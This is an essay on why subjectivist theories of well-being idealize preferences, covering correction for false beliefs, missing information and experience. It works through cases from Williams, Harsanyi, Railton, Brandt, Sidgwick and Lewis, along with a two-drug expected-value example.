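# Why idealize preferences? Correcting desires for false belief, missing information and incoherence

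## Desires, preferences and what it means to idealize them

Idealizing a person's preferences means replacing what she wants now with what she would want if her beliefs were true, her information sufficient and her preferences consistent with one another. Philosophers took up the idea because people sometimes get what they want and are disappointed. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) opens with a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage will fail. She marries him, and it does her no good. The paper also gives the reverse case, in which someone has no desire for pineapple but would love the taste if he tried it. He might still benefit from eating some, even though he doesn't want it.

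Both cases are awkward for subjectivism, the view that things are good for a person, or that she has reason to pursue them, because of her favouring attitudes. They are not a problem for anyone who thinks that knowledge or friendship is good for people whatever their feelings about it. Subjectivism is attractive because, as Heathwood (2014) puts it in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, it is hard to believe that we can benefit someone by giving her things in which she will remain forever uninterested. But if wanting a thing makes it good for a person, the marriage should have been good for the bride. Most subjectivists reply that her actual desire was the wrong one to consult.

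### Desires, and what they are supposed to explain

A desire is an attitude of favouring a single thing, while a preference ranks one option above another. Philosophers move freely between the two, which is usually harmless because someone who wants tea more than coffee will generally prefer tea. The difference matters when attitudes conflict, because only preferences can be circular, as when someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

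Desires can also be intrinsic or instrumental. An intrinsic desire is a desire for something for its own sake, while an instrumental desire is a desire for something as a means to something else one wants. Heathwood imagines a woman who wants snow in the mountains only so that the skiing will be good on her coming trip. The snow falls, but she has had to cancel, so the fulfilment of her instrumental desire is worth nothing to her. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, reports that all parties to the debate count only intrinsic desires. He later had a small doubt about this, because it seems good for a father to see the top marks he wanted on his son's report card, though his desire may well be instrumental.

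The restriction rules out many desires that rest on a mistake about means, without idealizing anybody. Some ill-informed desires remain, since people can want a thing for its own sake while knowing very little about it.

The word "because" in the definition of subjectivism expresses more than a correlation between what people want and what is good for them. Sobel insists that subjectivists take desires to *ground* value, meaning that the value exists because of the desire. A desire merely *tracks* a value if it indicates one that exists anyway. In Heathwood's history of welfare economics, A. C. Pigou held in 1920 that welfare consists of states of consciousness. He needed something he could measure, so he proposed to get at those states through money, and therefore through people's desires and aversions. For Pigou, desires tracked welfare. Later welfare economists dropped the states of consciousness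 and held that welfare consists in the satisfaction of preferences. Economists of both schools might record the same figures for the same purchases, but the later school takes desires to ground welfare rather than track it.

### The general form

Put schematically, a subjectivist theory of well-being has this form:

> X is good for A if and only if, and because, A would favour X under conditions C.

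The theories differ in which attitude replaces "favour" (desiring, liking, valuing) and in what replaces C. In *Subjective Theories of Ill-Being*, Kelley uses the term "proper conditions" clause and notes that subjectivists disagree about whether it refers to the actual world or to a possible world in which the person is idealized in some respect. Kelley's own definition of subjectivism is looser than the one above, because it requires only that the attitude be necessary and part of the explanation. It therefore includes hybrid theories on which a thing must also have some value of its own.

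An actual-desire theory counts only the desires a person really has. It is the case in which C changes nothing, so what the person would favour is just what they do favour. Heathwood calls such theories "actualist" and their rivals "idealist", but both fit the same schema.

One of his examples shows the schema at work. Somebody is dying for a slice of cherry pie, and wants it for its own sake. He does not know that he has recently developed a severe allergy to cherries. If C leaves him as he is, eating the pie is good for him, at least in itself. If C supplies the fact about the allergy, he would probably stop wanting the pie, and then eating it is not good for him. The "probably" is Heathwood's, and it matters. On an idealizing theory the verdict depends on what would happen to this man's desire when he learned the truth, and a sufficiently determined lover of cherry pie might go on wanting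 it. (Heathwood himself thinks that an actual-desire theory can handle the case, because the illness would frustrate so many of the man's other desires.)

### Harsanyi's "true" preferences

The economist John Harsanyi gave a definition that lists the defects separately. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977), he defended preference utilitarianism, the view that morality aims at satisfying people's preferences as far as possible. He accepted a principle he called preference autonomy, which holds that the only ultimate criterion of what is good for an individual is that individual's own wants and preferences. But he also thought it absurd that we should have the same obligation to help people satisfy utterly unreasonable wants as reasonable ones. A hedonist can call a want irrational when its object cannot give pleasure. Harsanyi had ruled out any such outside standard, so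 he had to find a basis for the distinction within the person.

Harsanyi distinguished between a person's *manifest* and *true* preferences. Manifest preferences are those his behaviour shows, including any based on false factual beliefs, careless logic, or strong emotions that for the moment greatly hinder rational choice. True preferences are those he would have if he knew every relevant fact, reasoned as carefully as possible, and were in the frame of mind best suited to rational choice. On this view, saying that someone wants what is bad for him means that his present aim conflicts with his own deeper preferences.

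The definition corrects for three defects: false belief, missing information and poor reasoning. The first two are distinct, since the person who has never tasted pineapple may have no false beliefs about it. Strong emotion belongs with poor reasoning, because Harsanyi objects to it only where it gets in the way of rational choice.

Coherence, the absence of conflict among an agent's preferences, is not on the list, but the first axiom of Harsanyi's theory covers it. The axiom is that everybody's personal preferences satisfy the postulates of Bayesian decision theory, which include a consistent ordering of the options. Someone who prefers x to y, y to z and z to x has no such ordering, so no utility function can represent her preferences. Careful reasoning might break the circle, but the definition does not specify how, or which of the three preferences would change.

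In a later paper, *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi switched to the term *informed* preferences, and called an actual preference *mistaken* when it conflicts with them. In his example, Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he falsely believes it is the best treatment. B would do nothing for him and medicine A would help, so his actual preference is for B and his informed preference is for A. Harsanyi admitted that nobody can observe informed preferences directly, and called them theoretical constructs. He also refused to count "spurious" preferences as real ones, however well informed the person is. These include the preferences behind compulsive hand-washing and those that people talk themselves into because they seem sophisticated.

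### What different authors correct

Sobel traces the approach to John Stuart Mill's test of competent judges. The root idea, as Sobel states it, is that if a person fully acquainted with both x and y intrinsically prefers x, moral considerations aside, then x does more for her well-being, whatever other properties the two have. Mill himself compared the quality of pleasures and relied on the verdict of all or almost all the people who had experienced both. Later writers still required acquaintance with both options but let each person judge her own case.

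In *The Methods of Ethics*, Henry Sidgwick replaced Mill's appeal to past experience with a perfect forecast. He also required that the person judge the thing attainable, a condition readers often overlook. He observed that prudent people learn to stop wanting fine weather or great wealth when they cannot get it, but do not think it any less good for that reason. Sidgwick did not in the end adopt a theory of this kind, but his formulation inspired the one in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In Rawls's theory, a person's good depends on the plan of life she would choose after careful reflection on all the relevant facts.

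Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), asked which desires would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the facts. Peter Railton, in "Facts and Values" (1986), asked what a fully informed version of a person would want for her actual self. Other accounts require less than full information. Sobel points out that Bernard Williams, writing about reasons for action, required only freedom from false belief, and that David Lewis, writing about value, required accurate powers of imagination but not knowledge of every truth.

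| Author | What the correction removes | What then counts |
|---|---|---|
| Mill | Lack of experience of one of the options | The preference of people who know both |
| Sidgwick | Poor forecasts of what having the thing would be like; resignation about what seems out of reach | What the person would desire with a perfect forecast |
| Harsanyi | False belief, missing information, careless reasoning, disruptive emotion | The person's "true" preferences |
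| Brandt | Desires that vivid exposure to the facts would extinguish | The desires that remain |
| Williams | False belief | What would motivate the person after sound deliberation |
| Railton | Missing information and lack of vivid appreciation of it | What the informed self would want for the actual self |
| Lewis | Inaccurate imagination | What the person would value with the option fully in view |

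These corrections differ, and the same person may rank her options differently under one than under another. A subjectivist therefore needs a reason for each condition she puts into C, as well as a reason for having conditions at all.

### Procedural and substantive idealization

Every correction in the table concerns how a preference comes about, and none specifies what the person must end up preferring. Sobel (2017), in *How to be a Subjectivist*, calls such idealizations procedural. A substantive idealization would require the person to desire whatever is worthy of desire, regardless of her own motivations. A theory that included one would no longer be subjectivist, because its explanation would rest on the worth of the object.

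Harsanyi's discussion of painkillers illustrates procedural idealization. It concerns a dying patient who risks becoming addicted to the drugs that relieve his pain. Harsanyi holds that the patient's own well-considered judgment settles what is in his interest. He supposes that most patients would keep taking the drugs. Sigmund Freud, in his last and very painful illness, refused any strong painkiller because he preferred to think clearly. Both choices can be fully informed, and nothing in the procedure favours either.

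It is easy to build value judgments into the idealization without noticing. When Heathwood states the informed-desire theory, he has the person know and vividly appreciate all the *non-evaluative* facts. This restriction is essential because if she also knew that some option was good for her, and responded to that fact as she should, the theory would rely on the value it set out to explain. Rawls imagined a talented man whose aim in life is to count blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. Many people feel sure that he would give it up if he knew what else he could do. Heathwood finds it hard to see why he must. Some philosophers suspect that those who feel sure have tacitly added a further step to the idealization, in which the man loses any desire for things that are not worth having.

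A procedural idealization can still be absurd. Sobel notes that a theory could privilege the desires a person has on Tuesdays, while wearing a hat, or on heroin. All of these conditions count as procedural, because none presupposes that some objects are worthier than others. Sobel therefore also requires that the procedure be a plausible way of revealing what the person really cares about. He concedes that the notion of a procedural idealization is hard to spell out and that perhaps nobody fully understands it yet. His added requirement is vague too, but some such requirement seems unavoidable, because without it a subjectivist has no more reason to look to informed desires than to the desires a person has on Tuesdays.

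### Exclusions that are not corrections

Harsanyi also argued that sadism, envy, resentment and malice must stay out of the social utility function, which measures everybody's satisfaction taken together, even when they belong to a person's true preferences. He held that utilitarian obligations rest on general goodwill, and that goodwill towards X, however great, cannot oblige anybody to help X hurt Y out of sheer malice. This reason applies whether or not X's preference rests on an error.

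Harsanyi's argument for excluding X's preference does not assume that X is confused. X may know exactly what his victim will feel and reason about it without error. Idealization would then leave his preference unchanged, and Harsanyi's argument does not rule out that satisfying it would make X better off. The exclusion concerns what other people owe X, whereas the corrections were meant to determine what is good for him. Excluding preferences also requires a separate standard, and Harsanyi admitted that he lacked a general one. He thought that a satisfactory theory of legitimate and illegitimate interests would be a major step forward, but left it for another occasion.

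Mill's proviso about moral considerations is a different kind of exclusion. A well-informed person may want to sacrifice her own good for someone else's. If every informed desire counted towards her well-being, this would not be a sacrifice. Theories of well-being therefore usually count only some informed desires, though Sobel says philosophers have found it difficult to specify which.

Subjectivist theories of reasons for action typically omit this last restriction, since a person can have reason to do things that don't benefit her. Otherwise they have the same structure. They hold that A has a reason to do X if and only if, and because, A would favour X under conditions C. They involve the same choices about C, and Sobel expects his defence of idealization to carry over from one kind of theory to the other. Well-being is the main example from here on, but reasons for action come up where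 an author's argument concerns them.

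## Preferences that rest on false beliefs

Bernard Williams imagined a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes the petrol in front of him for gin. The case comes from *Internal and external reasons*, his essay on what it takes for someone to have a reason to act, and writers on idealization still argue over it.

Williams asked whether the man who mistakes petrol for gin has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it. He found it very odd to say that the man has a reason, and natural to say that he only thinks he has one. But if the man does drink it, we can explain his action by citing his reasons, just as we could if the liquid had been gin. Williams decided that the man has no reason to drink it. He thought that a theory basing reasons on a person's motivations should bear on his rationality as well as explain his behaviour, so the reasons we ascribe to the man should be ones he could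 correctly ascribe to himself after deliberating. Williams added that if the man drinks the petrol, he acts rationally relative to his false belief.

### Mistakes about means

The man's mistake develops in four steps:

1. He wants a gin and tonic for its own sake.
2. He believes that this liquid is gin.
3. He therefore wants to mix this liquid with tonic and drink it.
4. The liquid is petrol, so drinking it will not get him a gin and tonic.

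(He may really want the gin for its taste, or to relax. That makes the chain longer, but it still ends in something he wants for its own sake.)

If someone tells him about the petrol, he gives up the belief in step 2 and with it the instrumental desire in step 3. He still wants a gin and tonic, and the correction serves that desire without anyone having to tell him what he should want to drink. Harsanyi's patient Ron made the same kind of mistake when he asked for the wrong medicine.

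David Hume described the mechanism in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He thought we can call a passion unreasonable only when it supposes the existence of something that does not exist, or when it leads us to choose means that will not achieve our end. Even then, he thought, the judgment is unreasonable and not, strictly speaking, the passion. He also claimed that passions give way without resistance once we see the mistake. Our willing of the means is only "secondary", he argued, so we become indifferent to the means when we learn that they will not produce the effect. Hume may have underestimated habit, but if the man still wants the liquid after he learns what it is, he no longer wants it as a way of getting gin.

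A means can also be a mistake even when it works. Heathwood imagines being thirsty and drinking from a river without knowing that it is polluted. The water quenches his thirst, as petrol could not for the man who wanted gin, but it also makes him sick. His false belief is about the side effects of drinking. The correction again relies on a desire he already has, the desire not to be ill.

### A choice between two drugs

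In most real choices people have to estimate how likely the bad consequence is. Suppose a patient is choosing between two drugs. Drug A will either relieve her symptoms, which is worth 10 to her, or cause a severe side effect, an outcome worth −20. Drug B gives partial relief for certain, which is worth 5. If *p* is the probability of the side effect, the expected value of A is

> 10(1 − *p*) − 20*p* = 10 − 30*p*.

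She believes that the risk is 1%. The true risk is 40%.

| Probability of the side effect | Value of drug A | Value of drug B | Drug she should prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (her belief) | 9.7 | 5 | A |
| 10% | 7 | 5 | A |
| 40% (the true risk) | −2 | 5 | B |

The correction reverses her ranking of the drugs but doesn't change her valuations of relief or the side effect. By those valuations, she would lose 7 units in expectation by taking drug A.

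The 10% row shows that a false belief need not produce a mistaken preference. If the true risk were 10%, her estimate would be off by a factor of ten, but she would still be right to prefer A. Her ranking changes only when the risk exceeds one in six, where 10 − 30*p* falls to 5.

Derek Parfit (2001) held that the facts provide our reasons, while the rationality of our desires and acts depends on our beliefs. By that standard, her original preference for A was rational given what she believed, though she had more reason to take B. A theory can therefore correct her belief without implying that she reasoned badly.

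Suppose 40% of patients like her suffer the side effect and nobody can tell in advance which ones. Learning that the true risk is 40% rather than 1% corrects her false belief, but it doesn't tell her whether she will suffer the side effect. If she knew she would not, she would rank A first again, at 10 against 5. An idealization that only corrects her beliefs about the odds can therefore produce a different ranking from one that supplies every fact, even though neither changes her valuations.

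### The bride and her sweetheart

The bride in Sobel's example, who does not know that she and her high-school sweetheart are incompatible, is a harder case. Whether correcting her belief is like telling the man about the petrol depends on what she wants, which the example leaves open.

Perhaps she wants a happy marriage and thinks that marrying this man is the way to get one. If so, her desire to marry him is instrumental, like the desire to drink the liquid in Williams's example. This reading makes the case easy, but it doesn't fit love very well, since she probably wouldn't be content with an equally happy marriage to someone else.

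It is more plausible that she wants a happy marriage to *him*. She is then mistaken about whether the marriage on offer is the one she wants. Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Getting what you want*, give some support to this reading. In their example, Millie says that she wants to drink milk but doesn't drink the spoiled milk in the refrigerator. They argue that people are disposed to do what they believe will satisfy their desires. Millie is not disposed to drink the only milk she thinks is available, so she cannot have a desire that any milk at all would satisfy. They insist that "I want to drink milk" is still true when she says it, although it leaves part of her desire unstated. Similarly, the bride can truly say that she wants to marry her sweetheart without having a desire that a wretched marriage to him would satisfy.

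Unlike Millie, who knows about the milk, the bride does not know that her marriage would be miserable. Her behavior cannot show us the limits of her desire, since she would walk up the aisle whether or not that desire extends to a miserable marriage. If she would call off the wedding if she believed the marriage would be miserable, that is evidence about what she already wants. Her better-informed response would reflect the content of her actual desire and would not have to ground anything.

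A blog post, *desires based on false beliefs* (2010), distinguishes three ways in which a desire can depend on a false belief. Its main example is a case of Parfit's, in which someone wants to hurt another person because he falsely believes that this person injured him. Applied to the bride, the distinctions come out like this:

- **Content.** She wants a marriage in which they are happy together. The marriage she gets frustrates her desire.
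- **Presupposition.** She wants to marry him on the assumption that they are compatible. Because they are not, the desire lapses, and the wedding neither satisfies nor frustrates it.
- **Cause.** She wants to marry him whatever the marriage turns out to be like. Her belief that they are compatible produced this desire, and may be keeping it alive, but the wedding satisfies it all the same.

Whether what she falsely believes is part of the content of her desire or a presupposition of it affects how well off she is. If it is part of the content, her desire is frustrated, which makes her worse off on a theory like Heathwood's, where the frustration of an intrinsic desire reduces well-being. If it is a presupposition, her desire lapses, which has no effect on her well-being. Neither reading makes the wedding good for her or requires replacing her desires with better-informed ones.

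The remaining reading is that her belief only causes her desire. According to *desires based on false beliefs*, most people who want revenge do not have a desire of this kind. They would presumably say no if asked whether they would want the other person to suffer even if he were innocent. Someone who said yes would strike us as very strange, but according to the post, desire theorists should accept that he has a reason to pursue what he wants. The post compares him to a person with a brain implant that would give him a brute desire to eat grass if he learned new facts about plant biology. That person's normal diet depends on his ignorance of those facts, but this has no bearing on what he should eat now.

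The comparison works less well for the bride. She would learn what the marriage would be like from the fact that she and her sweetheart are incompatible, whereas the man with the implant would learn nothing about his dinner from facts about plant biology. Her belief is closer to one in an example of Hume's, in which he longs for a fruit because he supposes that it tastes excellent and stops when someone convinces him otherwise. Hume distinguished this case from willing the means to an end. An obvious reply, which is sometimes right, is that if the bride wants the marriage for the happiness she expects, then happiness is part of what she wants, and the wedding will not satisfy her desire. But a person can begin to want something because of a feature she believes it has and end up wanting the thing itself, and she may have no settled answer to whether she would want it without the feature.

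Sobel holds that in such cases the desire is for the option "as it is falsely imagined to be". He grants that in an ordinary sense the bride does want to marry this man, but says that she misunderstands the marriage, so her desire does not respond to what it would really be like. If he is right, even an intrinsic and unconditional desire can involve a mistake. It is a further claim that such desires have no authority over what is good for her.

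### The argument for correction

For instrumental desires, the argument needs no claim of that kind. Let E be an end and M a supposed means to it.

1. A wants E for its own sake.
2. A wants M only because she believes that M will bring her E. *(This holds only for instrumental desires.)*
3. Her belief is false.
4. M brings her nothing else that she wants for its own sake.
5. A thing is good for A only if she wants it for its own sake or it brings her something that she wants for its own sake.
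6. So M is not good for A, even though she wants it.

If subjectivism is true, then all the premises are true when E is gin and M is drinking the liquid. The same principle applies to the drug example, but the argument needs a version with amounts because drug A often does bring relief. What each drug is worth to her depends on how she values the outcomes and on their true probabilities, rather than the ones she believed.

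The restriction to intrinsic desires enters at premise 5. Donald Hubin and Heathwood both use it to defend theories that count only actual desires, while David Enoch, a critic of idealization, replies that the restriction needs a justification. The distinction between intrinsic and instrumental desires is also open to dispute. *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being* stays neutral on whether to exclude instrumental desires, partly because they are hard to tell from intrinsic ones and partly because there may be no instrumental desires at all. The petrol case still holds if there are none, because then the man never wanted the petrol and needs only a true belief about it.

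Now suppose that the bride wants to marry her sweetheart for its own sake, whatever the marriage is like. Premise 2 is false of her. We could weaken it to say that she would not want the marriage if she did not hold a certain false belief. That is true of her, but the conclusion no longer follows, because premise 5 now allows the marriage to be good for her simply as something she wants for its own sake. To restore the argument we would have to add a premise:

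> A desire that depends on a false belief cannot make its object good for the person who has it.

The added premise assumes most of what an opponent would deny. Williams accepted a similar premise about reasons for action. He held that a desire gives a person no reason to act if its existence depends on a false belief, or if he is wrong to think that the action would help to satisfy it. As worded, the first condition covers intrinsic desires too. But Williams illustrated it with a man's desire to drink what is in a bottle, which the man has only because he wants gin and wrongly believes the bottle contains it. The example supports the rule for instrumental desires but is no argument for applying it to intrinsic ones.

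### When the false belief seems harmless

The added premise also has awkward consequences. Suppose a woman writes poetry every evening, mistakenly believing that she has a great gift. She enjoys writing and wants to do it for its own sake, but if she learned how ordinary her poems were, she would be mortified and lose the desire. The premise implies that her desire to write does not make writing good for her. That is hard to believe, since she spends her evenings doing what she most wants to do.

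The premise applies to the poet only because her belief *sustains* her desire to write. It would not apply if the belief had merely prompted the desire and she would now want to write without it. Heathwood gives the related example of someone who buys a gadget under the influence of a late-night infomercial, is glad when it arrives and stays satisfied with it. Heathwood says the buyer is better off, because an objectionable origin is not enough to make a desire defective. A defender of correction can agree, provided that the buyer, unlike the poet, would still have his desire if he knew the truth.

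One reply is to look more closely at what the poet wants. If she wants to write *good* poems, she is failing, and we can see that without correcting her desires. She presumably also wants to enjoy her evenings, and she would still want this if she knew the truth about her talent. Writing gives her enjoyable evenings now, so a theory that corrects her desires can still count it as good for her, as long as it does not also assume that she has learned the truth. Railton's theory allows this, because an informed version of her might well want her actual self to go on writing and never find out. But this reply preserves only the value of the enjoyment. If the poet cares more about writing than about enjoying herself, the added premise still discounts the desire that matters most to her.

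Heathwood's theory explains more simply why the poet benefits and the bride does not. It counts a desire as satisfied only while the person has the thing and still wants it. The poet keeps wanting to write, but the bride presumably stops wanting her marriage once she finds out what it is like.

To separate this test from the added premise, suppose that the husband despises his wife but hides it so well that she wants to be married to him for the rest of her life. If she wants his love, her desire is never satisfied, and Heathwood's theory can accommodate this. Suppose instead that she wants only to be his wife, and that her false belief in his love sustains this desire. Heathwood's theory then implies that satisfying her desire is good for her, while the added premise implies that it is not. Both she and the poet have an intrinsic desire that they would lose if they learned the truth, so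 it is hard to justify accepting the premise in the wife's case but rejecting it in the poet's.

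## Preferences formed without enough information or experience

A person can have no false beliefs about an option and still know too little about it. The man in Sobel's pineapple example may know that the fruit is sweet and slightly sour and that most people like it. He has no false belief to remove, so correcting his preference means giving him information or experience he lacks.

Correcting for missing experience can also add a desire instead of removing one. The man in Williams's example loses a desire when he is told about the petrol, whereas Sobel's man gains one when he tastes pineapple. Egonsson (2006) distinguishes two ways of understanding the demand that preferences be rational. On the weak reading, we only discount actual preferences that the person would not have if she were rational. On the positive reading, we also give weight to preferences that she doesn't have but would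 have if she were rational. The weak reading is enough to discount the bride's desire to marry her sweetheart, but only the positive reading can make pineapple good for someone who doesn't want it. The positive reading is bolder because it allows a desire nobody has to make something good for somebody. Egonsson doubts that much depends on the choice, since the weak reading has a similar problem. We would still have to explain why we should refuse to satisfy a preference because the person would lose it in a situation she is not in.

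### Missing facts and missing experience

In *Moral Realism* (1986), Railton describes Lonnie, a traveller abroad who lacks a fact. Lonnie feels miserable, wants to settle his stomach, and craves something familiar, a tall glass of milk. Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, who is Lonnie with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and no defects in his reasoning about means. The question is what Lonnie-Plus would want to want if he were in Lonnie's condition, not what he wants to drink now, since his own situation is different.

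Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated as well as homesick, and that travellers often cannot detect dehydration by introspection. Milk is hard to digest and would make things worse, while clear fluids would soon make Lonnie feel better and even help with the homesickness. Lonnie-Plus also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find clear fluids. Given all this, he might well want to drink them if he were in Lonnie's place, so Railton concludes that they are what is good for Lonnie.

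Most of this correction relies on something Lonnie already wants, a settled stomach. He resembles Harsanyi's patient Ron, except that Ron had a false belief about his medicine and Lonnie may have no beliefs about dehydration. But Lonnie also wants the milk because it is a familiar taste of home, and nothing Lonnie-Plus knows makes that desire a mistake, though it matters less to him than getting well.

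David Enoch mentions two other cases. In one, somebody does not want to go to the dentist, although the visit would be good for her. In the other, somebody wants a life of solitude without having properly imagined what it would be like. The dental patient may lack a fact, perhaps that she will lose the tooth if she doesn't go. The would-be hermit may already know all the relevant facts, such as that he will eat alone every day and that nobody will visit when he is ill. He lacks acquaintance with such a life, meaning a grasp of what living it would be like, and learning more facts may not give him that.

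The pineapple case is less clear than it looks, because a friend could tell the man that he would love pineapple. If he wants to eat things he enjoys, believing his friend gives him a reason to try some. He still doesn't know what pineapple tastes like, but he may not need to for this choice. Firsthand experience matters more when a person wants something for its own sake rather than for the enjoyment it brings, as the hermit may want solitude.

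A person can also know a fact without appreciating it. In *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter on Richard Brandt's theory, Piper considers a twenty-year-old who knows that at sixty she will greatly fear dying from lung cancer, but sixty is too far away for her to worry about it much. Her lack of concern isn't due to a false belief or missing information. The dental patient may be like this too, if she knows about the tooth but the drilling is tomorrow and the toothache is next year.

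### Sidgwick's forecast and Lewis's imagination

Sidgwick's "perfect forecast" was meant to supply facts and acquaintance together. In the passage that Sobel quotes, the desirable is what a person would desire if she judged it attainable by her own voluntary action and could foresee the state of having it. The forecast must be "emotional as well as intellectual". Applied to the hermit, the test goes like this:

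1. He supposes that the solitary life is his if he chooses it.
2. He foresees accurately how his days would go.
3. He foresees just as accurately how they would feel.
4. The strength of the desire he then has measures how desirable the life is for him.

If we could perfectly foresee what an experience would be like, we would no longer want things that appeal to us only from a distance. We would also lose the indifference that comes from inexperience. For example, a man who is indifferent to pineapple because he has never eaten it would want some with this foresight.

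A forecast of an option must include facts about it as well as how it will feel. If a husband despises his wife and hides it for the rest of her life, a forecast of how her marriage will feel would be pleasant, but it would omit what she would most want to know. Sobel therefore asks for an accurate understanding of the option, "phenomenological and otherwise", which would have to include the husband's contempt.

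In "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989), David Lewis took valuing something to be wanting to want it. He held, roughly, that a thing is a value if we would be disposed to value it when we had the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. The hermit would imagine a solitary life as vividly and thoroughly as he could, imagine doing without it, and then ask whether he wants to want it. This removes attractions and fears that depend on a sketchy picture of the option.

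The two tests can disagree about the same person. A reluctant addict may know exactly what the drug is like and want it intensely, while wishing he didn't. The drug is highly desirable on Sidgwick's test, at least considered apart from its consequences, but not on Lewis's, because the addict doesn't want to want it.

Both tests require a lot of imagination. Someone who has never tasted pineapple probably cannot imagine the taste, so he may have to eat some to meet Lewis's condition. Nobody can try out whole lives this way, yet Rosati (1995) describes theories on which full information includes what it would be like to live each of our possible lives. Critics doubt that one mind could hold all of this information.

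### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Brandt proposed a procedure that he thought psychologists could study. He called it cognitive psychotherapy, although Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, warns against confusing it with any school of therapy. Brandt took from actual therapies only the part that consists in confronting people with facts and logic. Sennett's account and the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Goodness and Rational Desire* (2008) together give these steps:

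1. The person takes an intrinsic desire or aversion, one that would persist if she put the thing's likely consequences out of her mind.
2. She gathers the relevant information that the science of her time makes available.
3. At an appropriate moment, when she is alert, she pictures this information in vivid detail and without doubting that it is true.
4. She does this repeatedly.
5. If the desire disappears, it was irrational. If it survives, or if the process produces it, it is rational.

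During the process, nobody may praise, blame, reward or punish her, use their prestige to sway her, or put her into an artificial state such as induced relaxation. Brandt excluded these influences because they could bring in someone else's values.

Suppose a dog bit a woman when she was four and she has disliked all dogs ever since. If she repeatedly pictures what most dogs are like and how rarely they bite, her aversion may fade in time. Piper describes cognitive psychotherapy in much the same way, as an attempt to modify idiosyncratic associations people learned in childhood and generalized too widely. Brandt also meant it to help with ordinary decisions. According to Velleman's *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), Brandt imagined a Harvard professor weighing an offer from Los Angeles and recommended that he ask which position he would prefer after the therapy.

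However, the woman's aversion might not fade. Brandt saw that people learn some desires so firmly at an early age that no amount of reflection will extinguish them, and he accepted that these count as rational. Sennett thinks this is a serious mistake. His examples are a compulsive eater who is fully aware of the danger to himself and an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing his family, job and friends. If vivid reflection leaves their desires intact, both are rational by Brandt's definition.

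Sennett suggests dividing desires into three groups instead of two. Desires that the therapy alters would be irrational, those it creates or strengthens would be rational, and those it doesn't affect would be neither. This avoids calling the alcoholic's desire rational, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with that desire. It also puts many harmless desires in the same group, since information may have just as little effect on someone's love of the sea.

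### The patient who would escape the side effect

The patient choosing between two drugs shows that even all the facts can leave it unclear what she should do. She values relief from drug A at 10, its side effect at −20 and partial relief from drug B at 5. Suppose the true risk of the side effect is 40%, as before, and she is among the 60% who would not get it.

| What her preference takes into account | Value of drug A | Value of drug B | Preferred drug |
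|---|---|---|---|
| Her belief that the risk is 1% | 9.7 | 5 | A |
| The best available evidence, a risk of 40% | −2 | 5 | B |
| Every fact, including that she will escape the side effect | 10 | 5 | A |

The first two rows correspond to Brandt's distinction between subjective and objective rationality, as Piper explains it in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*. A choice is subjectively rational if it is based on beliefs the agent's own evidence supports, and objectively rational if it is based on all the relevant information available. If a leaflet gives the risk as 1% and she has no reason to distrust it, choosing A is subjectively rational. If medical journals report the 40% figure, choosing B is objectively rational. The third row goes beyond both, because nobody can find out that she will escape.

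Drug A would turn out best for her, even though Drug B is the reasonable choice on the best available evidence. A doctor who knew only the odds would be reckless to recommend A. If the patient takes B, and researchers later develop a test which shows that A would have been safe for her, she has still chosen well, though she is 5 units worse off than she might have been. An idealization that supplies every fact is therefore useful for identifying what would be good for her but badly suited to guiding her choice.

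The same numbers show what it would be worth to her to know more. If a perfect test existed before she chose, she would have a 60% chance of learning that she could safely take A and a 40% chance of learning that she should take B. The expected value of choosing after the test is

> 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8.

Without the test, the best she can do is 5, so the test is worth up to 3 units to her. If the result could not change her choice, the test would be worth nothing to her for this purpose, however interesting she found it.

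Complete knowledge of the present might not include the outcome. In Railton's example, an observer ideally informed about the laws of physics and the initial conditions may still have to give a certain rate of radioactive decay a probability of one fifth. If the drug's side effect depends on chance in the same way, a version of the patient who knew every law and every present fact about her body would still put the risk at 40% and prefer B. She would return to A only if her information also covered the future. A theory that appeals to full information has to specify whether that includes information about the future.

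### How much information is enough?

Williams required relatively little idealization. He removed false beliefs and allowed some true ones to be added, since a person can have a reason to act because of a fact they don't know. But he thought the unknown fact must bear on the person's action fairly closely and immediately. Otherwise we should say only that the person *would* have a reason if they knew it. Lonnie's dehydration presumably meets this condition, but a fact he could discover only after years of medical research might not.

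Murphy (1999) points out that Sidgwick and Railton require perfect or full information, while Brandt requires only knowledge of established facts. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes raise the question of why we should stop at what science has established so far. Suppose that nobody discovers drug A's side effect until fifty years after the patient's death. She would still prefer A after learning all the science of her day, even if the drug ruined her life. Brandt's limit makes sense for a method of criticizing desires that people could actually use. But it is much less plausible as an account of what is good for her, because the drug does her the same harm whenever the side effect is discovered.

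The main reason to require full information is that we cannot list in advance the facts that will matter. Lonnie would not have thought to ask about dehydration. Any shorter list might omit the one fact that would have changed his mind, and supplying every fact seems to spare the theorist from having to say which ones are relevant.

Sobel suggests that Williams and Lewis required less than full information because a person can know accurately what an option would be like for her without knowing every truth, not because they doubted that more true beliefs would make her more ideally rational. If the information is meant to give her an accurate view of the option, as Sobel himself argues, that purpose gives no reason to add facts once she has one. Adding them anyway is safe only if they don't affect what she wants.

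### Vivid facts that correct nothing

Allan Gibbard argued that vividly contemplating an irrelevant fact may change a person's desires without correcting any mistake. For example, a man who loves having dinner with his friends knows in a general way what happens to food after people swallow it. If he repeatedly pictures the process in perfect detail for every guest at the table, he may come to find these dinners disgusting. He has not discovered that the dinners are any worse than he thought, but he is better informed than before and no longer wants to go. A theory that bases what is good for him on his vividly informed desires may therefore imply that the dinners are not good for him.

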